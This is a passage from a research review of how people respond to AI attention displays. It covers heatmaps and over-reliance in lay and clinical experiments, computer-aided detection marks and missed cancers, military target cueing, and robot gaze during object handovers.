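If heatmaps made people more willing to accept labels, that could explain part of the difference between the two ImageNet results, since most labels were wrong in the first and right in the second. The altered images may also have been harder for other reasons. The evidence of over-reliance is more direct for dog breeds, where Müller reports that heatmaps increased agreement with the AI's wrong answers.

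*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) examines a different mismatch, between people's agreement with an AI and the AI's certainty. The researchers asked 659 people to identify one handwritten digit each with an AI's help. The AI's answer came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar digits, a written explanation or no explanation. The researchers also varied whether the answer was right, whether the AI was certain and whether the digit was hard to read.

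Heatmaps did not make people more accurate, according to Müller's summary. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw heatmaps agreed with the AI more when it was uncertain and less when it was confident, which is the opposite of what people would do if they could read the AI's uncertainty from a heatmap.

Across the three kinds of explanation, participants seldom noticed that the AI was uncertain. They called it very confident in 84.3% of the cases where its uncertainty was low and in 77.8% of those where it was high. They were often overconfident themselves, reporting low confidence for only 34.5% of the digits the researchers had classed as hard.

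Many participants may have paid the explanation little attention. They ranked the image first among the things that had helped them decide, while the explanation came third when the AI was right and second when it was wrong. This suggests that people turned to the explanation more when the AI's answer looked doubtful. The median time was 189 seconds with a heatmap and 75 seconds without any explanation, although participants who saw an explanation had at least one more question to answer.

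The experiment is better evidence about explanations in general than about which kind is best, because each kind came with its own set of eight digits. Differences between the kinds may partly reflect the digits. Participants also made only one decision each, so they had no chance to learn what the heatmaps meant.

### From the right place to the right answer

Much of this over-reliance could come from users comparing the heatmap with where a person would look. A user sees that the heatmap marks the dog, knows that a person naming the breed would also look there, and concludes that the AI approached the task sensibly and is probably right. In an experiment by Ray and others that Müller reviews, people did tend to predict that an AI would be right when its heatmap marked relevant parts of the image. Other experiments found that heatmaps made people believe wrong answers.

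Users who assume an AI is right because its heatmap highlights the right object will be wrong when the AI misidentifies that object, for example by mistaking one terrier for another. They would need to know how often that happens, which a single heatmap doesn't show.

Lay users are particularly likely to reason this way when they don't know enough to check the answer. Someone who knows little about dogs can't tell whether the label is correct but can easily see whether the heatmap is on the dog, and may judge the label by that instead. Müller similarly suggests that heatmaps nudged people in the dog experiment towards agreement because they did not know the breeds. A program that always marks the most noticeable object would almost always pass a check of the heatmap's position, even though it has no connection to the AI.

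People also judge a heatmap by whether the AI's answer was correct. In a study of how people find bugs in image classifiers, participants tended to assume that the marked features were relevant when an image was classified correctly and irrelevant when it was misclassified. This makes it less likely that operators will learn from experience when to trust a heatmap. An operator who learns that an answer was wrong may blame the marked features even when the AI found the right features but misinterpreted them.

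Users who expect heatmaps to highlight what a person would look at can also under-rely on the AI if they reject correct answers that come with odd heatmaps. In one experiment in Müller's review, heatmaps helped people anticipate the AI's errors but made them worse at predicting its correct answers.

Research since the review, including Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of ten datasets, has not changed this picture much. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* (2025) still calls the evidence inconclusive on whether showing users which features mattered makes them more accurate. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) instead examines what affects how closely participants read explanations and whether they then change their minds.

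Two features of the older experiments limit how far they apply to current systems. Most used convolutional networks, which made many more mistakes on everyday photographs than a current model would. Operators of a more accurate AI would see fewer errors and might check the heatmaps less carefully, or the remaining errors might be of a different kind. Participants also had little at stake, although Lee and See's definition of trust includes having something to lose. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) addresses this by studying explanations for mushroom hunting, where accepting a wrong answer could be fatal.

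## How clinicians respond to attention heatmaps

Clinicians can check an image themselves, so heatmaps might help them reject wrong answers even if the maps seldom help laypeople. Most experiments on this were published before 2025 and tested convolutional networks or advice that the researchers had made up.

### Biased models with visible faults

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

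Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw highlights on the X-ray marking the regions that had most influenced the model's prediction.

The highlights could reveal the bias. In Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, described a model that was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people and whose explanation highlighted body fat. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes another case, in which the model relied on signs of age and highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not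 have.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference between the last two figures was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may therefore have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point benefit would not have offset the 11.3-point loss from the biased model.

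This result is disappointing, because lay users did best with heatmaps when they were looking for this kind of fault. The different tasks may explain this. The lay users had to decide whether to recommend a classifier, whereas these clinicians had to diagnose patients and saw only three biased predictions each. The highlighted features may also have seemed reasonable to the clinicians. Age and weight affect the risk of these diseases, so a clinician could take a highlight on bone or fat as a sign that the model was using the patient's risk factors.

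### What a heatmap adds to a diagnosis

Even when the AI is good, its diagnosis seems to provide most of the benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation outlined the most important regions and named the feature the AI had detected in each, such as black dots at the edge of the mole.

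The researchers added the names because a heatmap shows only where the evidence was. For example, a heatmap highlighting the lower left of a mole could mean that the AI had found a suspicious feature there or had responded to a surgical skin marking.

The clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant increase. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy significantly, but adding a heatmap did not. The table shows the clinicians' accuracy in the three experiments.

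| Task | Study | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | Jabbour and colleagues | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | Jabbour and colleagues | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Melanoma | Chanda and colleagues | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain scans | Neurosurgeons in the 2026 review | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

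Except with the biased model, the displays added 0.8 to 1.5 points. All the differences were in the same direction, so displays may have a small benefit. However, the dermatology participants and the neurosurgeons always saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the gain.

It isn't clear which clinicians benefit most. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment by Gaube and others in which 223 physicians judged X-rays with or without annotations. The annotations made internal and emergency medicine physicians more accurate but had no significant effect on radiologists. But in the melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of the technique gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used it were the most accurate group when they saw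 only the diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the explanation.

Two other experiments isolated the heatmap's effect by showing it to clinicians before the AI's diagnosis. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists classified 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. BI-RADS is a standard scale for reporting breast images, and category 4 means a lesion is suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. The radiologists were right 75.0% of the time without AI and 75.3% with a heatmap. When they changed an answer based on the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time.

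Accuracy rose significantly, to 77.8%, when the radiologists saw the AI's prediction and how certain it was along with the heatmap. Nobody saw the prediction and certainty without the heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmap contributed to this gain. The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first. The heatmaps mostly marked the edge of a lesion, while the radiologists looked for signs such as asymmetry and distorted tissue.

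In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) separated the cases that the AI got right from those it got wrong. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities, such as fractures, in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant judged three examinations from a set of 21, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and later with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

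| Participants' accuracy | Unaided | After heatmap | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was right, the two groups' combined accuracy stayed at 49.2% after the heatmap and rose to 62.6% after the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell slightly after the heatmap and a little further after the diagnosis. On examinations that contained an abnormality, the heatmap lowered accuracy significantly, from about 66% to 58%. A misplaced heatmap may have drawn attention away from the injury.

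Before seeing any AI output, both groups did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. The participants and the AI therefore tended to make errors on different cases and had many opportunities to correct each other. The participants benefited from the AI's correct diagnoses, but the heatmaps did not help them recognise its errors.

### Following right and wrong advice

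A mammography experiment gives the clearest evidence of how strongly an AI's suggestion can affect specialists. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to give each breast in 15 examinations a BI-RADS score from 1 to 5. The radiologists could click a button to see a suggested score. They believed the suggestions came from a real AI, but the researchers had written them and made 8 of the 30 wrong.

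The radiologists' scores were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Some of this difference may be due to the cases themselves, because the wrong suggestions may have been for breasts that were harder to score, and no group worked without suggestions. The standard was also strict, since a score that was one point off counted as wrong, and six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by one point. Still, the radiologists' errors generally matched the suggested errors in direction and size, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

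Those figures pool seven groups with different explanations and instructions. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and others could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape of the lesion. Some groups first watched videos that praised AI, criticised it or did both. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors.

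The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, often before looking at the suggested score. But a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand to mark the most likely site of disease. These heatmaps could look sensible even when the score was wrong, so they gave the radiologists little basis for rejecting it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about heatmaps that look plausible than about heatmaps that accurately show what a model relied on.

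The radiologists over-relied on wrong suggestions, but they also rejected many correct ones. They were right 64% of the time, while accepting every suggestion would have raised that to 73%. When they disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays each with a simulated AI assistant. Some of the advice came with local explanations, which highlighted part of the X-ray, and some with global explanations, which showed similar images from earlier cases. The kind of explanation affected the physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust, even when they were not aware of it.

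Paul Yi, one of the study's senior researchers, said in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that physicians who saw local explanations (highlights on the image) tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was accurate. Faster acceptance saves time when the advice is right but leaves less chance to catch an error. The study compared highlights with similar images, so it can't show whether highlights are better than no explanation.

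The melanoma experiment showed a similar tendency. Explanations significantly increased clinicians' overall agreement with the AI, from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not significant, so explanations may not have made over-reliance worse. Still, agreement rose more for wrong diagnoses than it did overall, so it must have risen less for correct ones. The results provide no evidence that explanations helped clinicians distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

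### Trust and agreement with the heatmap

Explanations often raise clinicians' trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies from a March 2023 search. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

In the melanoma experiment, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.5% on average and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, although accuracy barely changed. Their trust seems to have depended largely on whether the AI agreed with them. They rated it 7.55 on average when the AI reached the same diagnosis and 4.80 when it did not. Trust was almost the same whether the AI was certain (6.95) or uncertain (6.96), even though the display showed how certain it was.

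The system that Chanda and colleagues trained on dermatologists' annotations had more sensible-looking attention than an ordinary network but was not much more accurate. Its heatmaps were on average 35.9 times as strong inside the mole as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, and the ordinary network's was 80%. A clinician who trusted it much more because it focused on the mole would have overestimated how much better it was.

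Clinicians may also lose trust in an AI whose diagnosis they accept. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 radiographers specially trained to write diagnostic reports. The radiographers marked any abnormality they saw on an X-ray and then compared it with the AI's heatmap. In the 144 comparisons where they had found an abnormality, they disagreed completely with the heatmap 45.8% of the time, agreed partly in 31.9% and fully in 22.2%. But their consensus matched the AI's diagnosis on 26 of the 30 examinations.

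The more the radiographers agreed with a heatmap, the more they trusted the AI, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. The correlation between trust and agreement with the diagnosis was weaker, at about 0.37. A poorly placed heatmap could therefore reduce trust in an AI that is usually right, though it might have little effect on decisions. The radiographers said they would definitely change their diagnosis in only two of 216 cases, and their willingness to change it was unrelated to their trust. The experiment used the radiographers' consensus as the correct answer, so it can't show who was right when the group and the AI disagreed.

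Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, found stronger distrust. Their network identified distal myopathy, a group of muscle diseases, in MRI scans with about 95% accuracy. Seven radiologists reviewed its heatmaps for five images. They complained that the highlights were too broad, fell outside the muscles or missed part of the disease. None agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two said they tended to.

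The radiologists were probably right to distrust the heatmaps, and their low ratings do not necessarily mean that they trusted an accurate model too little. Blurring the regions that the heatmaps ranked as most important changed the network's output on average about as much as blurring the least important ones, so the heatmaps seem to have reflected little of what the network used. The paper describes the trust rating sometimes as trust in the model and sometimes as trust in its heatmaps, and the radiologists may have been rating the heatmaps. They also did not have to accept or reject any of the network's diagnoses, so it is unknown whether their distrust would have led them to reject correct ones.

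The radiologists did not fully agree about where the disease was. By one measure, the heatmaps matched a senior radiologist's outlines better than five of the seven radiologists did, but by another they matched much worse than any of the seven did. So when a clinician disagrees with a heatmap, the heatmap is not necessarily wrong.

### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians often ask for heatmaps, even though experiments have found that heatmaps do little to improve their decisions. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, November 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. The radiologists had all used AI for chest X-rays daily for about four years. They considered heatmaps and confidence levels the most essential information a system could display. One said the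 heatmap increased his confidence "because I can see what it saw".

The interview guide included specific questions about heatmaps and confidence levels, which probably made the radiologists more likely to mention them, but their reasons are still informative. Several described reading the X-ray first, forming an opinion, consulting the AI and then looking again at any area where they disagreed. In that routine, a heatmap can be useful as a reminder of where to check, even if it doesn't explain the AI's answer. They wanted to be able to switch it on and off and to see which finding each highlighted area belonged to.

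In a study by Jungmann and colleagues, three of four radiologists valued the heatmap as a way to check the AI's quality, although it hadn't made the group significantly more accurate. The radiologists said that a plausible heatmap, together with a certainty of 70% to 80%, could persuade them to change their diagnosis. A plausible heatmap could therefore sway them even if, as in the 2026 study of chest X-ray errors, a sensible location is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

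The two groups in Thailand mostly thought that doctors trust AI too little. The mammography results suggest that the same people can trust it both too little and too much, since those radiologists rejected good suggestions and accepted bad ones. Some of the Thai radiologists had noticed over-reliance too. One thought that newly qualified doctors were more likely to accept the AI's output without question. In the 2025 radiography experiment, students did report changing their minds after seeing a heatmap more often than qualified radiographers, 23.5% of the time compared with 14.3%.

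Clinicians' enthusiasm may also depend on the quality of the system they have in mind. The Thai radiologists were describing commercial or hospital tools they had used for years, and they saw no examples during the interview. Participants in the myopathy study saw specific heatmaps with obvious flaws. Clinicians can want heatmaps in general and still dislike bad ones, so an interview about heatmaps in general is weak evidence about whether clinicians will trust a particular display.

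### Small samples, simulated advice and artificial error rates

The experiments with four, seven and twelve specialists can show how people used a display, but samples this small can easily hide a small effect or make a chance one look large. Jungmann and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 between neuroticism and how often their radiologists changed a diagnosis, but they tested only four people, too few to make the correlation reliable. Only eight studies, about one in six of those assessed in the 2026 review, were rated as having a low risk of bias, and one of the eight tested people who were not medical experts.

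Even studies with larger samples can test clinicians under artificial conditions. In the 2025 radiography experiment, about 43% of participants used a mobile phone and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation, which probably lowered their accuracy. Radiologists in Jungmann's study saw cropped images without patient information. Simulated advice lets researchers control when the AI is wrong, but the errors may not resemble those of a real system. Studies that use hand-drawn heatmaps also can't show how clinicians would respond to the blurred or misplaced highlights that real methods produce.

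Frequent errors may also make clinicians more suspicious of an AI than they would be of a more accurate one. The AI was wrong on 43% of the radiography examinations, and the researchers made 27% of the mammography suggestions wrong. In the radiography experiment, average trust fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale from beginning to end, although each participant saw only three examinations.

The results of Jabbour and colleagues show how much the overall benefit depends on this rate. Suppose that a share q of the cases comes with a biased prediction and the rest with an ordinary one. With explanations, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

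4.4(1 − q) − 9.1q

With explanations, the AI raises clinicians' accuracy on average if fewer than about 33% of cases come with biased predictions. Without explanations, the limit is about 20%. In the experiment, half of the AI-assisted cases came with biased predictions, so the AI lowered accuracy on average with or without explanations. In a hospital where bias affected one case in twenty, the AI would raise average accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points with explanations and 2.2 without. These are rough estimates, because the differences between the two conditions were uncertain and clinicians might behave differently if biased predictions were rare.

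Newer papers have not filled these gaps. The 2025 radiography paper uses data collected in 2021, so its results are weak evidence about current AI. The Thai radiologists described learning a system's typical mistakes over years of use, and the experiments were too short to test this. Some of these radiologists now recheck the kinds of findings that their system often gets wrong. Their experience suggests that a fair test would follow clinicians over many cases, tell them the eventual diagnoses and compare a group with heatmaps to one without.

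## How marked regions affect what operators look at

An attention display can lead to over-reliance even if the operator never considers whether the system's answer is plausible. A mark on an image draws the operator's eyes, leaving less time to look at the rest. The operator may then miss something the system did not mark, even without trusting the system more than before.

An error of commission is acting on a false mark, such as reporting a tumour because the software drew a box around a harmless shadow. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no signal, such as missing a tumour that the software did not box. Studies of AI advice can easily overlook omissions, because an unmarked tumour may come with no answer for the operator to accept or reject.

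Most evidence on how marks affect search comes from studies of arrows and boxes, which are simpler than heatmaps but, like them, show where a system has found something.

### Target cueing in military simulations

Military researchers studied this problem long before current AI. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested 16 people, half of them military personnel, in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998). Participants sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on three walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. They searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards soldiers, and became a targeting frame once the target was in view. The arrows came from the simulation rather than a real detector, and they were always correct.

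In one study, participants searched for targets, some of which were marked with an arrow. A nuclear device occasionally appeared near a tank or a soldier, always without an arrow. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and displayed it at a higher contrast than the other targets. Participants found about 98% of the ordinary targets, and the arrows made them much faster at finding mines. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank marked with an arrow. Military training did not prevent this effect.

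Part of the difference may have arisen because each trial ended once the participant reported one object. Participants who followed the arrow straight to a tank had less time to come across the device. Cues could have the same effect outside the laboratory if people stop searching after their first find.

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), participants noticed unexpected targets next to a cued object more often when cues were right 75% of the time than when they were always right. The journal article *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) describes 16 military personnel who searched for targets while piloting an unmanned aircraft, with cues at the same two levels of reliability. But imperfect cues are less useful for finding the targets they mark. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues,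 2022) suggests that people either lose time checking them or follow them automatically and make errors when the cues are wrong.

A more accurate system may therefore leave fewer targets unmarked but make people more likely to miss each one.

### Cancers that the computer failed to mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image that may contain disease. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied an early system for mammograms in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). In an earlier evaluation, it had placed about two marks on each woman's set of images, so most marks were false. A British trial with 50 readers had found that the marks did not significantly change their average performance.

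Alberdi and colleagues studied what happened when the software missed a cancer, using 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, put marks only in the wrong place for 11 and put no marks on 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the marks, and 19 other readers later judged them without. The table shows how often their decisions to recall a woman for further tests were correct.

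| Case | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, false marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was for cancers on images with no marks. The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, so some of this difference may reflect differences between the readers. Readers with CAD also recalled fewer women without cancer and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, although the difference for marked cancers was not significant. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Excluding these, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%, but those figures come from only five cancers.

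Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully. They may also have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues thought both were possible but did not track eye movements. Readers had some reason to find a lack of marks reassuring, because the software marked so many healthy images.

The problem was hard to detect from the readers' opinions of the software. It missed two thirds of these cancers, compared with about a third in the earlier trial. Of the ten readers who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer seemed distracting.

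### Eye tracking with AI marks

Eye tracking can help show whether an operator never looked at something or looked at it and dismissed it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of three radiologists with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience. Each read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, then read them again at least two weeks later without boxes. The researchers had placed the boxes so that the "AI" found 80% of the lesions and left 80% of the X-rays without lesions unmarked, and they told the radiologists these figures.

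The table shows the number of correct decisions with boxes and, in brackets, the number without. Matsumoto and colleagues do not give separate results for lesions with a box only in the wrong place, but these can be calculated from their overall figures.

| Type of X-ray | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with a correct box, of 96 | 80 (67) | 95 (79) | 82 (61) |
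| Lesion with no box, of 12 | 8 (7) | 2 (8) | 7 (5) |
| Lesion with a box only in the wrong place, of 12 | 9 (7) | 0 (8) | 6 (6) |
| No lesion, false box, of 12 | 11 (12) | 2 (7) | 10 (12) |
| No lesion, no box, of 48 | 35 (45) | 47 (31) | 42 (46) |

All three radiologists found more of the correctly marked lesions with the boxes, but only Radiologist 2 relied heavily on them. With boxes, Radiologist 2 missed 22 of the 24 lesions that the AI had missed (errors of omission), compared with 8 without boxes. Radiologist 2 also wrongly reported a lesion on 10 of the 12 X-rays that had a false box and no lesion, and accepted the false box in 8 of those cases (errors of commission). Even so, Radiologist 2 made more correct decisions overall with the boxes (146 of 180) than without (133), because agreeing with the AI every time would have given 144 correct decisions.

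The other two radiologists did no worse on lesions the AI missed. They rejected most of the false boxes, but they also reported more lesions on X-rays that had no lesion and no box. They may have searched harder with the AI's help, or become more willing to call something abnormal.

On X-rays with a correctly marked lesion, eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also searched more widely, taking 4.9 seconds longer overall and looking at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. But the session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra looking may have come from unfamiliarity with the task. Of the three radiologists, Radiologist 2 was the fastest on these X-rays and looked at the least of the lungs.

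The study's appendix gives gaze data for the other X-rays, but its columns for the two sessions appear to be swapped, because its figures for correctly marked lesions are the reverse of those in the main results. If so, on X-rays with neither a lesion nor a box, Radiologist 2's gaze typically travelled less than half as far with the AI as without it (2,230 pixels compared with 4,759). On X-rays with an unmarked lesion, this radiologist looked at more of the lungs with the AI than without it (62% compared with 41%) but still missed most of the lesions. The radiologist may have noticed something and dismissed it because there was no box, but this evidence comes from only eight X-rays.

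A mammography study published in July 2026 found clearer signs that readers searched less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Readers also made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) and had shorter gazes in these cases. This may be the study that Taib, Partridge and colleagues describe in *Automation bias in action*, whose ten readers worked in the UK's national breast-screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. If so, experience did not prevent these effects.

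Searching less of an image is not always harmful. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared mammogram reading with and without AI in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with cancer. They found more cancers with the AI and took no longer, as Iversen (2025) reported in *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*. Matsumoto and colleagues note that with the AI, these radiologists looked at less of the breast but spent longer on the lesions. This is a better use of their time if the AI marks the right places.

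AI can also change radiologists' answers without marking anything on the image. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (October 2025) asked eight radiologists and medical students to report on chest X-rays in three ways: writing free text, filling in a structured form, or correcting a form that an AI had filled in. Agreement with a panel of experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the structured form and 0.71 with the AI-filled form. The average time per X-ray fell from 88 seconds to 37 and then 25.

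Most of the change in gaze came with the structured form. Readers spent less time looking at the report, and beginners in particular gave a larger share of their attention to the X-ray. Adding the AI's suggestions made the answers more accurate but did not significantly change any measure of gaze further, so the suggestions seem to have worked mainly by changing what readers concluded rather than where they looked. However, the study had only eight readers and could easily have missed a modest effect on gaze.

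### When marks help more than they harm

Designers mark regions because marks can make search much faster and more accurate. Warden and colleagues asked people wearing an augmented-reality headset to find one of 32 objects placed around a room. An arrow pointing to the object cut the average search time from 10.2 to 4.9 seconds and the error rate from 18.8% to 7.3%. A picture of the object helped much less than the arrow, so the benefit came largely from knowing where to look. But the arrow was always right, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have followed it blindly.

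Marks can also correct a weakness in how experts search. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) cites evidence that radiologists never look directly at about a third of the lung nodules they miss in cancer screening. A correct mark could draw their attention to those nodules. Radiologists did look at the other missed nodules, so for those a mark would also have to change their judgement.

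Whether marks help people find more targets overall depends first on how many targets the system marks. Let r be the share of targets that it marks correctly, G the gain in people's detection rate for those targets, and L the loss for the others. Marks increase the number of targets people find if

rG > (1 − r)L

For Radiologist 2, G was about 17 percentage points and L about 58. The AI therefore had to mark at least 78% of the lesions for this radiologist to find more with it than without it. It marked 80%, and the radiologist's overall detection rate rose only from 79.2% to 80.8%. If it had marked only 70%, with the same G and L, the rate would have fallen by about 6 points. This calculation ignores false alarms and treats all lesions as equally important. If unmarked targets are more serious, like the nuclear device in the military experiment, marks can do more harm than good even when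 people find more targets in total.

L can vary, because people can search more widely when they know that a system misses things. The results with partly reliable cues suggest that they do this, but the mammogram readers' questionnaires suggest that people don't always notice when a system gets worse.

People miss many more targets when targets are rare, as *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* notes, so correct marks are especially valuable in screening. But rarity also gives operators few chances to learn what a system misses. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI marks 90% of the cancers, a reader will see an unmarked cancer about once in 2,000 cases. Most of the experiments described here had far higher rates of cancer and AI error, so they may underestimate how often readers would miss an unmarked cancer in practice.

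People who search an image before seeing the marks can keep some of the marks' benefit while overlooking less. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared marks that appeared with the image and marks that appeared only after people had searched it. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, without raising more false alarms. Letting people choose whether to see the marks worked less well because few chose to.

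Telling operators to search before they consult the marks may not be enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the mammograms first, but they had the marked printouts beside them from the start. Software can enforce the order by withholding the marks until the operator has recorded a first judgement. This loses much of the time that guided search saves, which matters more to a soldier under threat than to a radiologist reading screening mammograms.

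## Gaze and attentive behaviour in robots and vehicles

People often follow a robot's gaze as they follow one another's, so a robot can direct where they look without marking anything on a screen. If it turns its head towards a cup, people can see which part of the task it is attending to and guess that it will reach for the cup next. A robot can also turn towards its user to show that it is attending to them. The user may feel noticed or cared for, but the gesture is not evidence that the robot can lift the cup without spilling it.

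### Gaze that shows what a robot will do next

In *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) studied how people hand objects to each other by filming 12 volunteers passing water bottles in 120 handovers. In 68% of these, the giver looked at the spot where the bottle would change hands and made no eye contact. In another 13%, the giver also looked up at the receiver's face near the end. The researchers then programmed both patterns into a PR2, a two-armed robot with a movable head. In a third version, the robot's head stayed pointed at the ground while its arm reached out.

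The robot offered bottles to 102 people, and the researchers analysed data from 96 of them. Each person took two bottles, with a different gaze pattern each time. People reached sooner for the second bottle, so the researchers compared only the first reaches. The arm took about 2.02 seconds to arrive at the handover point. When the robot looked at that point, people began to reach after 1.91 seconds on average, just before the arm stopped. When it looked at the ground, they began after 2.54 seconds. When it looked at the handover point and then at the person's face, the average was 2.26 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

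Moon and colleagues suspect that some people started to respond, saw the robot look up and paused to return its gaze. Zheng, Moon and Gleeson (2014) later analysed videos of 97 people frame by frame in *Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers*. They found that the robot's head movements changed where people looked as well as when they reached, and that this explained some of the earlier unexpected results.

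People did not clearly prefer the gaze that made them reach soonest. Of the 32 who compared eye contact with a gaze only at the handover point, 21 preferred eye contact, but none of the differences in preference was significant at the 5% level. People also tended to favour whichever handover came second. Twelve praised the robot for looking at them, and another twelve noticed no difference between the two handovers.

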